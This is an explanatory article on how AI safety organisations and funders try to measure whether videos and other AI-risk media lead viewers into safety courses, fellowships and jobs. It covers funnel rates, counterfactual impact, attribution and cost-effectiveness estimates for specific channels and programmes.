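# Measuring conversion from AI risk audiences to safety courses, fellowships and jobs

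## The steps from AI risk media to a safety job, and who counts them

AI safety is the field of research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Charities and philanthropic funders pay for videos, podcasts, books and websites about these dangers, partly because they hope some of the audience will later take jobs in the field. Measuring conversion means trying to find out how often that happens. The vocabulary comes from marketing. A *funnel* is the series of steps from first contact with an idea to a job, with fewer people at each step, and a *conversion rate* is the share of people at one step who reach the next.

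Much of the published evidence comes from three organisations that work at different steps between AI risk media and safety jobs. 80,000 Hours gives free career advice through a website, a podcast, one-to-one advising, a job board and, since 2025, a video team with a YouTube channel called AI in Context. It describes its current focus as existential-scale problems created by advanced AI (80,000 Hours, 2026). Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 lists "causing career changes" among the video team's aims.

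BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and now runs free, cohort-based online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. More than 10,000 people have taken one, according to its *About us* page, and the organisation has raised $71 million to help people move into full-time work on these problems.

MATS is a research fellowship that pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher, often from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, for ten to twelve weeks of paid work. It offered $5,000 a month plus housing and a computing budget for its autumn 2026 round. MATS presents itself as a remedy for a "talent pipeline bottleneck" in the field.

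All three need to know whether people move from one step to the next. 80,000 Hours evaluates its impact centrally and uses the results to decide what to run. In 2025 it cut its advertising after an internal analysis of the users the advertisements brought in. Funders have a more specific reason, since the shortage of people is part of why they fund the work. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder, supports work on catastrophic risks partly because relatively few people work on them full-time (*Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*). Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes a grant round that also covered global health, animal welfare and climate. Staff judged career-advising and fellowship programmes in six countries by the number of high-impact career transitions per unit of budget. They found that applicants monitored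 their outcomes in very different ways, and they are considering clearer standards.

In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Abramovitch tried to rank AI safety channels for donors by viewer-minutes per dollar, weighted by his own judgement of the audience and the message. He began with YouTube because its metrics were the easiest to gather. A funder may have to choose between media and training programmes, since the listing *Capacity-building grants for AI risk* describes a Coefficient Giving call open to both. To compare a fellowship's cost per career with a video's cost per viewer-minute, a donor needs a conversion rate between minutes and careers, and nobody has a well-founded one.

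### One invented person and her records

Karin is a fictional software engineer, but the organisations in her story are real. One evening YouTube recommends her an AI in Context video, and she watches half of it. 80,000 Hours records one more view and a fraction of an *engagement hour* (one hour that one person spends watching, listening to or reading an organisation's material), but not her name. According to *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context* (2025), the video team tracks views and watch hours but has no good data on who watches or whether watching changes what they do.

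Some weeks later Karin looks up 80,000 Hours and signs up for its newsletter. This creates the first record of her as an individual, which contains little more than an email address. The record doesn't necessarily show that she saw a video before subscribing. 80,000 Hours announced its first AI in Context video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, and many of the early viewers came from there. A person who appears as both a viewer and a subscriber could therefore have started as either.

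Karin sees BlueDot mentioned in the newsletter, hears about it from a colleague too, and applies for a course. BlueDot then collects information about her, including her career stage, her answers to open questions and, later, her attendance and final project. It also asks where she heard of the course. Jones (2024) explained in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that BlueDot sorts those answers into rough categories, among them 80,000 Hours, the YouTube channel Rational Animations and the YouTuber Rob Miles. Karin types "a colleague", so her answer leaves out the video that started her interest. Jones, who was then running this analysis for BlueDot, conceded that its tracking was "not ideal" for understanding how people got from learning about the course to applying, but said BlueDot had since improved it. 80,000 Hours learns that Karin enrolled only if somebody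 reports it.

After the course she applies to MATS, which has a two-stage application. MATS records her score, her mentor and whether she finished, along with the names of the people it turned down. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 such programmes and found that all of them score applicants numerically and keep the contact details of those they reject (Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*). Those records include *near-miss applicants*, people rejected with scores close to those of the last people accepted. They are the closest thing the field has to a comparison group for seeing what happens to similar people without the programme.

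Then Karin finds a research post on the 80,000 Hours job board and gets it. Her employer has a record of the hire, which everyone earlier in the chain wants. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the organisation surveyed 91 employers to collect some of this information and learned of about 181 new *placements*, known cases of a person taking a job, fellowship or similar role through a service. 80,000 Hours expects its running total to be too low because it learns of hires late and reporting is incomplete. Its earlier review allowed for an undercount of up to a factor of three. Its headhunting service, which suggests candidates to employers, also lacks records of many people who are hired. In a 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours noted that roughly half the people eventually hired for the roles it searches for were never in its database.

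The records also overlap. 80,000 Hours counts a MATS fellowship as a placement if the person found it on the job board. MATS counts the job that follows the fellowship as one of its own results. BlueDot can count that job too, because Karin graduated from its course. Each count can be correct, but adding the three together would count one engineer as three or four successes. A shared register would solve this, though so far it is mostly a plan. In the comments under Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS suggested a database of everyone working in AI safety. Thomas-Walters pointed to Talent Commons, which another organisation, Kairos, is building to share information about programme participants and job applicants with their consent.

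### What the funnel multiplies

With the newsletter folded into the first step, Karin's route gives a short formula:

jobs = audience × p1 × p2 × p3

Here p1 is the share of viewers who take a course, p2 the share of those course-takers who win a fellowship, and p3 the share of those fellows who get a safety job. People in the field reason this way informally. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum announcement *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* followed the links from the video to the careers page to the job listings. The commenter estimated that tens of thousands of people would consider a change of career, a figure that depends on the assumption that 1% of viewers would do so.

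Multiplying the rates is exact only if each rate describes the people who came through the previous step, which published rates seldom do. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. That figure includes any alumni who were already established researchers when they applied, so it may not hold for fellows who started from a YouTube video. The formula also leaves out anyone who skips a step, such as a viewer who goes straight to a job.

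A rate can't go into the formula unless its denominator is stated. BlueDot advertises that "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months", and Thomas-Walters objected that it doesn't define an impactful role or give the denominator or method. The figure would mean something very different if it covered everyone who finished a course than if it covered only those who answered a survey.

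Suppose, though, that somebody has measured every rate properly. The product still answers only how many viewers ended up in jobs. To learn how many jobs the video caused, one needs a difference between two probabilities:

P(job | exposed) − P(job | not exposed)

The bar means "given". The first term is the chance that a viewer ends up in a safety job. The second is the chance that the same person would have ended up in one if the video had not existed. The difference is the video's *counterfactual impact*.

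In an invented example, a video has a million viewers, and 0.2% of them take a course. Of those, 5% win a fellowship, and 80% of the fellows get a job. Most of the viewers who take a course were already curious about AI risk and would have found one through a friend or a search engine.

| Invented figures | One million viewers | The same people without the video |
|---|---|---|
| Take a course | 2,000 | 1,900 |
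| Win a fellowship | 100 | 95 |
| Get a safety job | 80 | 76 |

The funnel yields 80 jobs, but its counterfactual impact is four jobs, or four per million viewers, which is about the smallest effect a survey could detect. Everything in the left-hand column is true, and better record-keeping would not change it.

Nobody observes the right-hand column, so analysts look for a substitute, and an obvious one is people who did not watch. Suppose that one in a million members of the general public gets a safety job (this figure is also invented). Subtracting gives 80 − 1 = 79 jobs, which is almost twenty times the video's actual effect of four jobs. The other 75 are a *selection effect*, a difference in outcomes that comes from who applied, was chosen or, in this case, chose to watch.

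The funnel can also rank projects in the wrong order. Suppose a second video reaches a million viewers, most of whom had never heard of the subject, and ten of them end up in safety jobs, including two who would have done so anyway. The funnel ranks the first video higher, by 80 people to 10, even though the second has more counterfactual impact, by eight to four. The AI in Context retrospective suggests that a similar difference may separate YouTube viewers from readers of the 80,000 Hours website: the viewers are less likely to belong to the target audience and probably less engaged, but fewer of them would have found the organisation otherwise. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no data on who is watching to test it.

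Even the four jobs may overstate the gain to the field. For Thomas-Walters, a job counts as a gain only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer could not have filled the role with someone equally good. The second condition concerns *replacement*. If four other engineers would have done Karin's and her colleagues' jobs just as well, the video changed who works in AI safety without increasing the amount of safety work done.

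### Why media are harder to trace than courses

Courses and fellowships have lists of participants, and selective ones also have lists of the applicants they rejected. A video has no rejected applicants and its audience is anonymous, so 80,000 Hours cannot contact a sample of viewers two years later, or a sample of people who nearly watched. It can ask people who reach a later step what they remember, but this leaves out every viewer who never gets there. When a reader of the retrospective asked what the team was evaluating for, the author replied that the team had not yet worked out an end metric and did not know how much impact it was having.

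Results also take a long time to appear. Kidd says the most important results of MATS, such as new organisations and senior hires, come 6 to 18 months after the fellowship ends, and a video's viewers start several steps further back. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* relied on survey answers from 2024. By the time a video's results are in, its makers have released many others and the job market has changed. Viewers' memories of what influenced them also fade. Abramovitch spoke to a few people who credited their careers at least partly to Rob Miles, who has been making videos for about ten years.

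The phrase "at least partly" raises another difficulty, because people meet many sources on the way. *Attribution* means assigning credit for an outcome to one or more of the things a person saw or did beforehand, and the result depends on the rule used. A rule that favours the first contact credits Karin's job to the video, while one that favours the last credits it to the job board. If every contact counts in full, the video, the newsletter, the colleague, BlueDot, MATS and the job board are each credited with a whole career. BlueDot's application form relies on *self-report*, a person's own answer about what influenced them, and such answers can be vague even about the previous week. Jones (2024), in *What do applicants mean when they say they come from LinkedIn?*, traced at least 32% of the applications that named only LinkedIn to BlueDot's own paid advertising there. Better tracking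 can correct an error like that, but it cannot show whether Karin would have applied without the video, because even a complete log would record only what she did see.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people enrol because the topic already interests them, so whoever runs a course will "never know" which of their later steps it caused. Staff on a course that rejects applicants could learn something about this by following up the people they narrowly turned down, but Bernardi's claim is closer to true for a video. YouTube makes it even harder to tell what a video caused, because a recommendation system that works well will show a video about AI risk to people who were already likely to care about the topic, including some who were already on their way to a course. The share of people who clicked on the first AI in Context video when YouTube showed it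 to them rose over time. The retrospective attributes this to YouTube finding viewers who liked the video better than the early ones, many of whom had come from the newsletter.

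## Counting views and watch time

YouTube Studio, the dashboard for channel owners, shows views, watch time and subscribers. YouTube's help pages describe one tab on how the audience found a video and another on engagement. A third tab estimates how many different people watched the channel in the previous 28 days and shows some of their demographics, though YouTube warns that data on geography, gender and traffic sources may be limited. These figures describe the audience as a whole, so a creator can learn what share of viewers live in Germany but not who they are.

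YouTube (2026) changed its definition of a view on 24 August 2026. It now counts a view from the first frame, including when a video starts to autoplay while someone's cursor rests on the thumbnail. The old measure, which required a click or a few seconds of watching, is now called an "engaged view". 80,000 Hours published its view counts for AI in Context before the change, so they are best compared with a newer video's engaged views. Using the newer video's views instead would make its audience seem larger and less likely to act.

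The totals can also hide real effects. Hank Green, a popular YouTuber, urged his followers to watch the second AI in Context video twice so that YouTube would recommend it more widely, and many commenters wrote that they had subscribed because of him. Yet Chana Messinger, who runs the video team at 80,000 Hours, could find no obvious bump in the subscriber graph and no noticeable effect on views (*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, 2025). If the graphs don't show the effect of Green's recommendation, they won't show a few career changes either.

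### What the first two videos cost

The first video, released in July 2025, dramatises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. The second is about the incident in which Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". Messinger gives these figures:

| | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
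| Watch hours | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total cost with staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Published cost per engagement hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |

She dates the view counts to December 2024, seven months before the first video came out, but evidently meant 2025. The last row also doesn't quite match the rows above it. For the first video, $160,000 divided by 1.4 million hours is $0.11, as published, but for the second, $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42, which differs from the published figure.

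The cost of staff time is less certain. Subtracting the direct costs of the first video leaves about $110,000 for about 450 hours of work, or $244 an hour. A few months earlier, Aric Floyd, the channel's host, had told Abramovitch that staff costs for the same video were about $75,200. That figure brings the total to $126,000, or $0.09 per engagement hour. For the second video, Messinger assumed another 450 hours without asking the team again. These differences matter little because the next step multiplies the cost by between three and three hundred.

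Messinger estimates that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. She doesn't derive this range, which rests on her guess that viewers are a less promising audience than readers but harder to reach by other means. With this adjustment, the first video cost about $0.33 to $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The second, at $0.42 per hour watched, cost about $1.25 to $125.

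The first video's 1.4 million hours of watch time are equivalent to somewhere between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading on the website. According to 80,000 Hours, the entire website recorded 157,239 engagement hours in 2024. At that rate, the video equals between about eleven days and three years of engagement with the website.

The reading hour may not deserve to be the gold standard. The average view of the first video lasted between nine and ten minutes, so an engagement hour combines about six people, most of whom left well before the end. But the website's 2024 hours came from 6.6 million visits, averaging under a minute and a half each. Both averages include a minority who stayed for a long time, and those people probably account for most of the value. So 80,000 Hours would learn more by comparing how many people spent at least half an hour with each than by comparing total hours.

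Messinger argues that even if an hour of the first video is worth only 1/300 of an ordinary engagement hour, the video compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. Messinger presumably had internal costs for each programme, but the published accounts are too coarse to check this. 80,000 Hours spent $10.38 million in 2024 and recorded 578,733 engagement hours across all its material, or $18 an hour. At 1/300, the video cost $33 per equivalent hour, nearly twice that average, and it would match the average at about 1/160. These numbers are crude because the spending includes the advising service and the job board, while the hours exclude time spent using them. Most of the hours are also podcast listening rather than reading.

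The discount also affects the whole organisation's apparent growth. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours had recorded more than twice as many engagement hours as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. That total counts an hour of video the same as an hour of reading, although no value in Messinger's range makes them equal.

She hoped to have a clearer idea of the right end metric within a quarter or two, but 80,000 Hours' updates from the first half of 2026 don't include one. In March, it reported that the second video had passed three million views and that the video team had doubled in size. While advertising jobs there in May, Koehler (2026) put the first video above ten million views. The organisation's strategy page describes the video programme's goal as making narrative, documentary-like films about AI risk, and that goal doesn't include any effect on viewers.

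The first video ends with a section on what to do, and its description links to the 80,000 Hours website, BlueDot and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Each of them could count the visitors who arrive through those links, so this intermediate figure ought to exist, but the retrospective doesn't include it. Messinger does admit that the team wants viewers to do something and isn't sure what. The team has since built a new landing page to accompany its third video. Clicks would still give only a minimum for the response, because they would miss viewers like Karin, who looked up 80,000 Hours some weeks later.

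### Weighting the minutes

Abramovitch's ranking of AI safety channels, which he made with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, attacks the same problem with a formula. He took GiveWell as his model, a charity evaluator known for publishing the spreadsheets behind its recommendations. The formula is:

adjusted minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

Multiplying the first three terms gives viewer-minutes. Abramovitch collected views and lengths with a script and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, unless a creator sent him real figures. The cost is net of any revenue from advertising and sponsors, and includes unpaid work at the rate the creator could have earned elsewhere.

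The other three terms are judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience, where 1 is a person picked at random from the world's population. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but would go as high as a billion for a video watched only by the president of the United States.
- Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well a video conveys something important. The reference is an average Rob Miles video. If someone would swap four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles, that video gets 1/4.
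- Qm is alignment with the donor's own views. It runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to −1 for its opposite.

Abramovitch found that good channels deliver roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, he calculated that paying people the world's average wage to watch would yield ten minutes per dollar, YouTube advertising about eight, and a Super Bowl advertisement 24, after tripling the Super Bowl figure for its American audience.

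Comments on the Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, describe how Abramovitch chose the audience weights. Over three days he asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. He messaged four acquaintances who worked in AI safety, and met the rest at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a regular social event called Taco Tuesday. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch created the audience category in response. He gave Miles a 12 and Rational Animations, an animated channel with far more views, a 4.

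A donor wants to know how likely a Miles viewer is to go into AI safety, but Abramovitch's poll measured something closer to how likely a person already in AI safety circles is to have watched Miles. The second probability can be close to 100% even when the first is tiny, and it tends to be higher for creators who have been around longer. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, raised both points and noted that Miles had been almost the only "AI safety YouTuber" for about eight years.

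Abramovitch accepted that his sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, but he also had an argument that didn't depend on it. Many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, a computer science channel with a young, technical audience. If income is a rough guide to influence, the average American already scores about 7, because average income is about $86,000 in the US and $12,000 worldwide. He therefore thought 12 was too low for Miles. This argument is better than the poll, but it supports a high weight for almost any technical channel in English. BlueDot's acceptance rates for applicants who come from Rational Animations are more direct evidence about an audience than either the poll or the income argument.

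Miles's own score depends heavily on the audience weight. The first estimate gave him 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar. His fidelity is 1 by definition. If his alignment is also 1, an audience weight of 12 gives him 379 adjusted minutes per dollar, which is above the range for a good channel. The weight of 4 that Rational Animations received would give him 126, which is below that range.

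The supposedly objective terms in the formula changed just as much. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, that people had watched his own channel for 46 million minutes, and that his appearances on Computerphile added an estimated 97 million. He estimated that the ranking had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up, which is consistent with how Abramovitch treated everyone else. A formula can't settle whether a donor who pays Miles should get credit for minutes watched on somebody else's channel.

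Trazzi also corrected the ranking's figure for his TikTok account, which was 18 minutes per dollar. With his actual watch time and the $8,000 he considered his cost, the figure was 389. Abramovitch insisted on a cost of about $26,000, to include weeks that Trazzi had worked without pay, which makes it 160. Abramovitch gave the account an overall quality weight of 0.1, while Trazzi arrived at 1, mostly by raising its fidelity from 0.1 to 0.45. The same account therefore delivers either 16 adjusted minutes per dollar, which is worse than the Super Bowl, or 160, which puts it among the good channels. Trazzi was rating his own account, and had first set its fidelity at 0.9 before halving it when another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in.

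Abramovitch expected people to disagree about the weights and invited them to copy the spreadsheet and use their own. Chen wrote that the two of them were more confident in the relative rankings than in the value of one adjusted minute. That seems to put too much confidence in the rankings, because changing a weight or correcting a watch time reorders the channels, and a donor choosing between channels needs the order to be right.

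### Minutes or actions

The formula counts the hundredth minute that someone watches as equal to the first. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, suspected that it is worth far less, and tested the ranking by removing the quality weights and sorting the channels by views per dollar. He then sorted them again by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of views per dollar and minutes per dollar, after scaling each to its average. Dickens used the original data, before most of the corrections. Some of his results:

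| Channel | Views per dollar | Place by views, of ten | Place by geometric mean, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok account | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution (podcast) | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Rob Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The ranking hardly changes except for the short clips, which move a lot. Abramovitch reported that short videos were not among the most cost-effective, and another commenter objected that this followed directly from choosing minutes as the unit.

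The same commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch for an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure which of these he preferred, but said he would choose the hour if five or six million people watched it, so he also seems to value later minutes slightly less. Dickens suggested valuing a view by the logarithm of the minutes watched, which makes an hour worth about six times as much as two minutes. The hour-long video would then need about 17 million viewers to match the short one. That is about three times Abramovitch's figure, a small difference compared with the factor of 100 between the ends of Messinger's range.

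A more basic complaint is that minutes of any kind are the wrong thing to count. One commenter compared adjusted minutes to the number of bednets a malaria charity hands out, when what matters is how many cases of malaria it prevents. Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, compared two videos made to support this view. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video made to get people to email their political representatives through a ControlAI tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4million views and would have produced 35,000 emails at the same rate. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that it had produced many fewer than 2,000. He proposed replacing minutes with successful calls to action per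 view.

The example shows that watch time can be a poor guide to action. It is weaker evidence about careers, because the email took only 17 seconds, according to the video. A method that rewards quick responses will favour videos that promote easy actions. Trazzi conceded that his measure could be short-sighted, since some videos may be the first step in a change that takes years.

Abramovitch replied that he also wanted to buy career changes, protests and letters to the government, and that minutes were a stand-in for them. He asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting less than a minute. In his experience, people spend one to three years with effective altruism material before making a significant career change, so accumulated time is reasonable to count. Another commenter answered that hardly anyone acts on any single video, and that a short clip is useful because it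 leads YouTube or TikTok to show the person more of the same. Both explanations are plausible, but they imply opposite advice about whether to fund clips or long videos. Choosing between them would require following individual viewers over time.

Two suggestions in the thread would use outside data. Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, proposed using the prices advertisers pay, which he put at 10 to 100 times lower per view for short videos than for long ones. Those prices reflect how readily an audience buys things, so they are only loosely related to careers. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, described surveying people after they read or watched something. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and still held the new view later. His "conversion rate" measures changes of opinion, which are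 closer to an outcome than watch time is, but somebody would still have to find out how many of those people go on to change jobs.

Chen regretted not asking grantmakers beforehand what they would pay for one adjusted minute. They would have found this hard to answer. Most funders probably have a firmer idea of what they would pay for an additional person working on AI safety, and one can work backwards from that to a price per minute.

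### A hypothetical break-even

Suppose a funder values an added recruit at a fixed sum, where "added" allows for both counterfactual impact and replacement. Then:

break-even recruits per million views = cost ÷ (value per recruit × millions of views)

The values per recruit below are invented, as is the third video, which costs as much as the first but gets only 50,000 views.

| Hypothetical value of one added recruit | *AI 2027* video | MechaHitler video | Invented video with 50,000 views |
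|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.36 per million | 1.3 per million | 64 per million |
| $100,000 | 0.18 per million | 0.64 per million | 32 per million |
| $500,000 | 0.04 per million | 0.13 per million | 6.4 per million |

If a recruit is worth $100,000, the first video had to add only two recruits from its 8.9 million views to pay for itself. It would be surprising if it added fewer, but no survey of viewers could detect an effect that small.

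The last column is there because the first video was an unexpected hit. The team had predicted between 15,000 and 50,000 views. With 50,000, the video would have needed the same two recruits from an audience less than a hundredth of the size. By default, one should expect later videos to do less well than the first, as Messinger wrote in the comments on Abramovitch's ranking. A funder deciding whether to pay for the next video should average over hits and flops.

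The costs may also be too low. As of its March 2026 update, 80,000 Hours had four staff on its video team. If each earned between $125,000 and $145,000, the range Koehler gives for an operations job supporting Floyd, salaries would total at least $500,000 a year. A team that released two videos a year would then spend at least $250,000 per video on staff alone, compared with the $110,000 implied for the first video. Every figure in the first column would roughly double but still be low.

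Messinger's discount can be used to convert the same threshold into reading hours. If a video hour is worth 1/300 of a reading hour, the first video supplied the equivalent of 4,700 reading hours and needed to add one recruit per 2,900 of them to break even at $100,000. At that rate, the website's 157,000 hours a year would add about 54 recruits. If a video hour is worth 1/3 of a reading hour, the break-even rate is equivalent to the website adding only one recruit every two years. 80,000 Hours has a much better chance of estimating how many recruits its website adds than how many a video adds, because some readers later sign up for things and give their names.

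## Where applicants come from and who is accepted

BlueDot asks applicants where they heard about a course. The results depend partly on the applicants' history and partly on how BlueDot words the question and categorizes the answers.

A free-text box records whatever sources the applicant remembers, and staff then have to sort the answers. A menu avoids the sorting but steers applicants towards the listed sources, and those who came from a small, unlisted YouTube channel are counted only as "other".

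The result also depends on whether the form asks for applicants' first contact with the subject, what last prompted them to apply, or every source. Suppose 100 people apply for a course. Forty discovered the subject through Miles and later followed a link from 80,000 Hours, 30 knew only 80,000 Hours, and 30 heard about it from a friend.

| Rule (invented figures) | Rob Miles | 80,000 Hours | Friends | Total credit |
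|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Last prompt | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Tick all that apply | 40 | 70 | 30 | 140 |
| Split equally | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

Miles is credited with between 0 and 40 applicants from the same group, depending on how credit is assigned. Asking applicants about their first contact may still leave him uncredited if the question is about the course, because a viewer can learn about AI risk from Miles and about BlueDot from somebody else. A programme that wants to measure the influence of media has to ask separately how people first came across AI safety.

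For its June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot Impact tracked where applicants came from by using tagged links in its advertisements and asking on the application form how people had heard about the course. If the tag pointed to LinkedIn but the applicant wrote that a friend had mentioned the course earlier, BlueDot credited LinkedIn with 0.7 of an applicant. BlueDot acknowledges that the 0.7 is an assumption. Tags also miss people who apply later by another route, and overcount when somebody sends a tagged link to friends. LinkedIn's own count left out users in the European Economic Area, which confused BlueDot's staff when they tried to match it with theirs.

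Applicants who answered only "LinkedIn" had found the course in several different ways. Jones sent a follow-up survey to 125 of them, all of whom had applied within the previous three months, and 51 replied. Twenty-six had seen an ordinary post, 15 had seen an advertisement, five had found the course some other unpaid way, one had seen a job advertisement, and four couldn't remember. Jones reports that "at least 32%" came from paid advertising, which is 15 of the 47 who remembered. That is too high for a minimum, because 74 people didn't reply. The share of all 125 would be 12% if none of the people who didn't reply or couldn't remember came from advertisements, and 74% if all of them did.

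Applicants may also have a reason to favour one answer about how they found a programme. BlueDot Impact offers $2,000 for each referred person it accepts to its *Incubator Week*, a programme for people who want to found organisations. An applicant to such a programme has a motive to name the friend who sent her a podcast and leave out the podcast.

### BlueDot's March 2024 course

The most detailed public breakdown by source is Jones's analysis of BlueDot's March 2024 AI alignment course. About 51% of applications and 60% of accepted participants came through a recommendation, so applicants with a recommendation were about 1.4 times as likely as the others to be accepted.

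The "recommendation" category includes people who read about the course on a website as well as people whose colleagues urged them to apply. Of its 60 percentage points, Jones assigned 20 to the effective altruism community, 20 to unspecified referrals and 15 to 80,000 Hours, counting both its website and its advisers. The remaining 5 cover Rational Animations, Rob Miles, MATS and two other organisations. Media could account for up to a third of the category, plus an unknown part of the unspecified referrals. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which runs a summer research fellowship, similarly reported that personal connections and effective altruism sources were the most common routes to its application form.

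Organic search (unpaid search engine results) supplied 8% of applications and 8% of accepted participants. Some of these people had probably heard of BlueDot elsewhere. One participant described reading the curriculum, searching for BlueDot's name and finding a Reddit thread about the course before applying.

BlueDot didn't publish every figure for individual sources, so some cells in this table are blank. LessWrong is a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

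| Source | Accepted (of applicants) | Highly engaged (of participants) | Dropped out | High-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | | | 30% |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | | | 16% |
| Organic search | | | 7% | |
| Rational Animations | 15% | 45% | 9% | |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Whole course | | 30% | 17% | 15% |

"Highly engaged" means a participant missed at most one session. A high-quality project had to be novel, well written and directly relevant to AI safety.

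Rational Animations had the second-lowest acceptance rate but the highest engagement rate. Multiplying the two gives a fairer comparison for someone deciding where to look for applicants. For every 100 applicants from each source, BlueDot got about seven highly engaged participants from Rational Animations (15 × 0.45) and about five from LinkedIn advertisements (14 × 0.33). It got about 17 from 80,000 Hours, if those participants were as engaged as the course average. Rational Animations therefore yielded a bit less than half as many highly engaged participants per applicant as 80,000 Hours, although its acceptance rate was only about a quarter as high.

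Jones didn't publish the sizes of the groups, but judging by the percentages they were probably tiny. If the 45% and the 9% for Rational Animations describe the same people, the smallest group that fits is 11, with five highly engaged participants and one drop-out. The next smallest is 22. The two figures of 33% for LinkedIn would fit a group of three, and Jones warned that BlueDot had accepted few people from that source. With groups of 11 and three, one fewer highly engaged participant from Rational Animations would cut its yield from seven to between five and six per 100 applicants, and one more from LinkedIn would raise LinkedIn's yield to nine. The order of the two sources could therefore easily be due to chance. The absence of good projects from LinkedIn could be too, since three average participants would produce none about 60% of the time.

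Chance seems a likelier explanation than stricter selection for why the Rational Animations participants did well. BlueDot accepted roughly the best seventh of that group, compared with more than half of the 80,000 Hours applicants, but its ratings of applicants barely predicted engagement on this course. Staff had rated some participants "strong yes", and 28% of them were highly engaged, compared with 30% of the others.

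The low acceptance rate is harder to attribute to chance, but it covers only applicants who named Rational Animations, many of whom probably applied fairly soon after watching a video. A viewer who spent the next year reading 80,000 Hours would probably have named 80,000 Hours instead. Suppose that 100 viewers apply, 70 of them directly and 30 after that year of reading, and that BlueDot accepts each group at the published rate for its source. BlueDot would accept about 10 of the 70 and 17 of the 30, so the true acceptance rate for viewers would be about 28%. The table would still show 15% for Rational Animations, and it would list most of the accepted viewers under 80,000 Hours.

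Jones suspected that applicants from 80,000 Hours and LessWrong did well because they were more likely to share BlueDot's framing of AI safety and had thought about how they might contribute. Staff didn't consider the source unless an applicant mentioned it in the main answers. If he is right, the acceptance rate partly measures how much AI safety material people had already absorbed. Someone new to the subject would score badly, even though a course might change her plans.

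He also looked up a few of the people BlueDot had rejected and thought it should probably have accepted some of them, because they appeared to be seriously trying to enter the field or to have already got in. Many good participants had been borderline applicants, often because their applications were vague about their path to impact.

His evidence that the ratings had some value is weaker than it looks. Applicants rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". Participants counted as strong if they had a "strong yes" rating, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation, so everyone with a "strong yes" qualified automatically. That would lower the share of neutrals even if the ratings were random. Better evidence is that facilitators picked out 11% of the "strong yes" group and 5% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

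Jones called the engagement and quality measures "highly lossy proxies for impact". Attendance favours people with regular schedules, and some of the best participants were busy with senior jobs. Some skipped the project because they were already doing similar work for their employer. PhD students produced high-quality projects at a rate of 27%, compared with 6% for postdocs and professors, so the rate is probably a poor measure of research ability. Jones suggested that LessWrong's 30% may similarly reflect people with time and a habit of writing up small projects. The source figures don't adjust for career stage or country, so they can't separate the effect of a source from the kind of people who use it.

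Project quality also depends on how BlueDot runs the course. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 28% of participants in the next round produced a high-quality project, almost double the March figure. BlueDot had added templates, more explicit goals and more feedback from other participants. Comparing participants from one source in one round with participants from another source in the next would therefore be misleading.

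BlueDot does not appear to have published a comparable breakdown since. The June retrospective covers paid advertising by platform, and the costs it reports imply that BlueDot accepted about a third of LinkedIn applicants, up from 14% three months earlier. BlueDot had replaced its advertisements in between, so the 14% rate does not apply to LinkedIn users in general.

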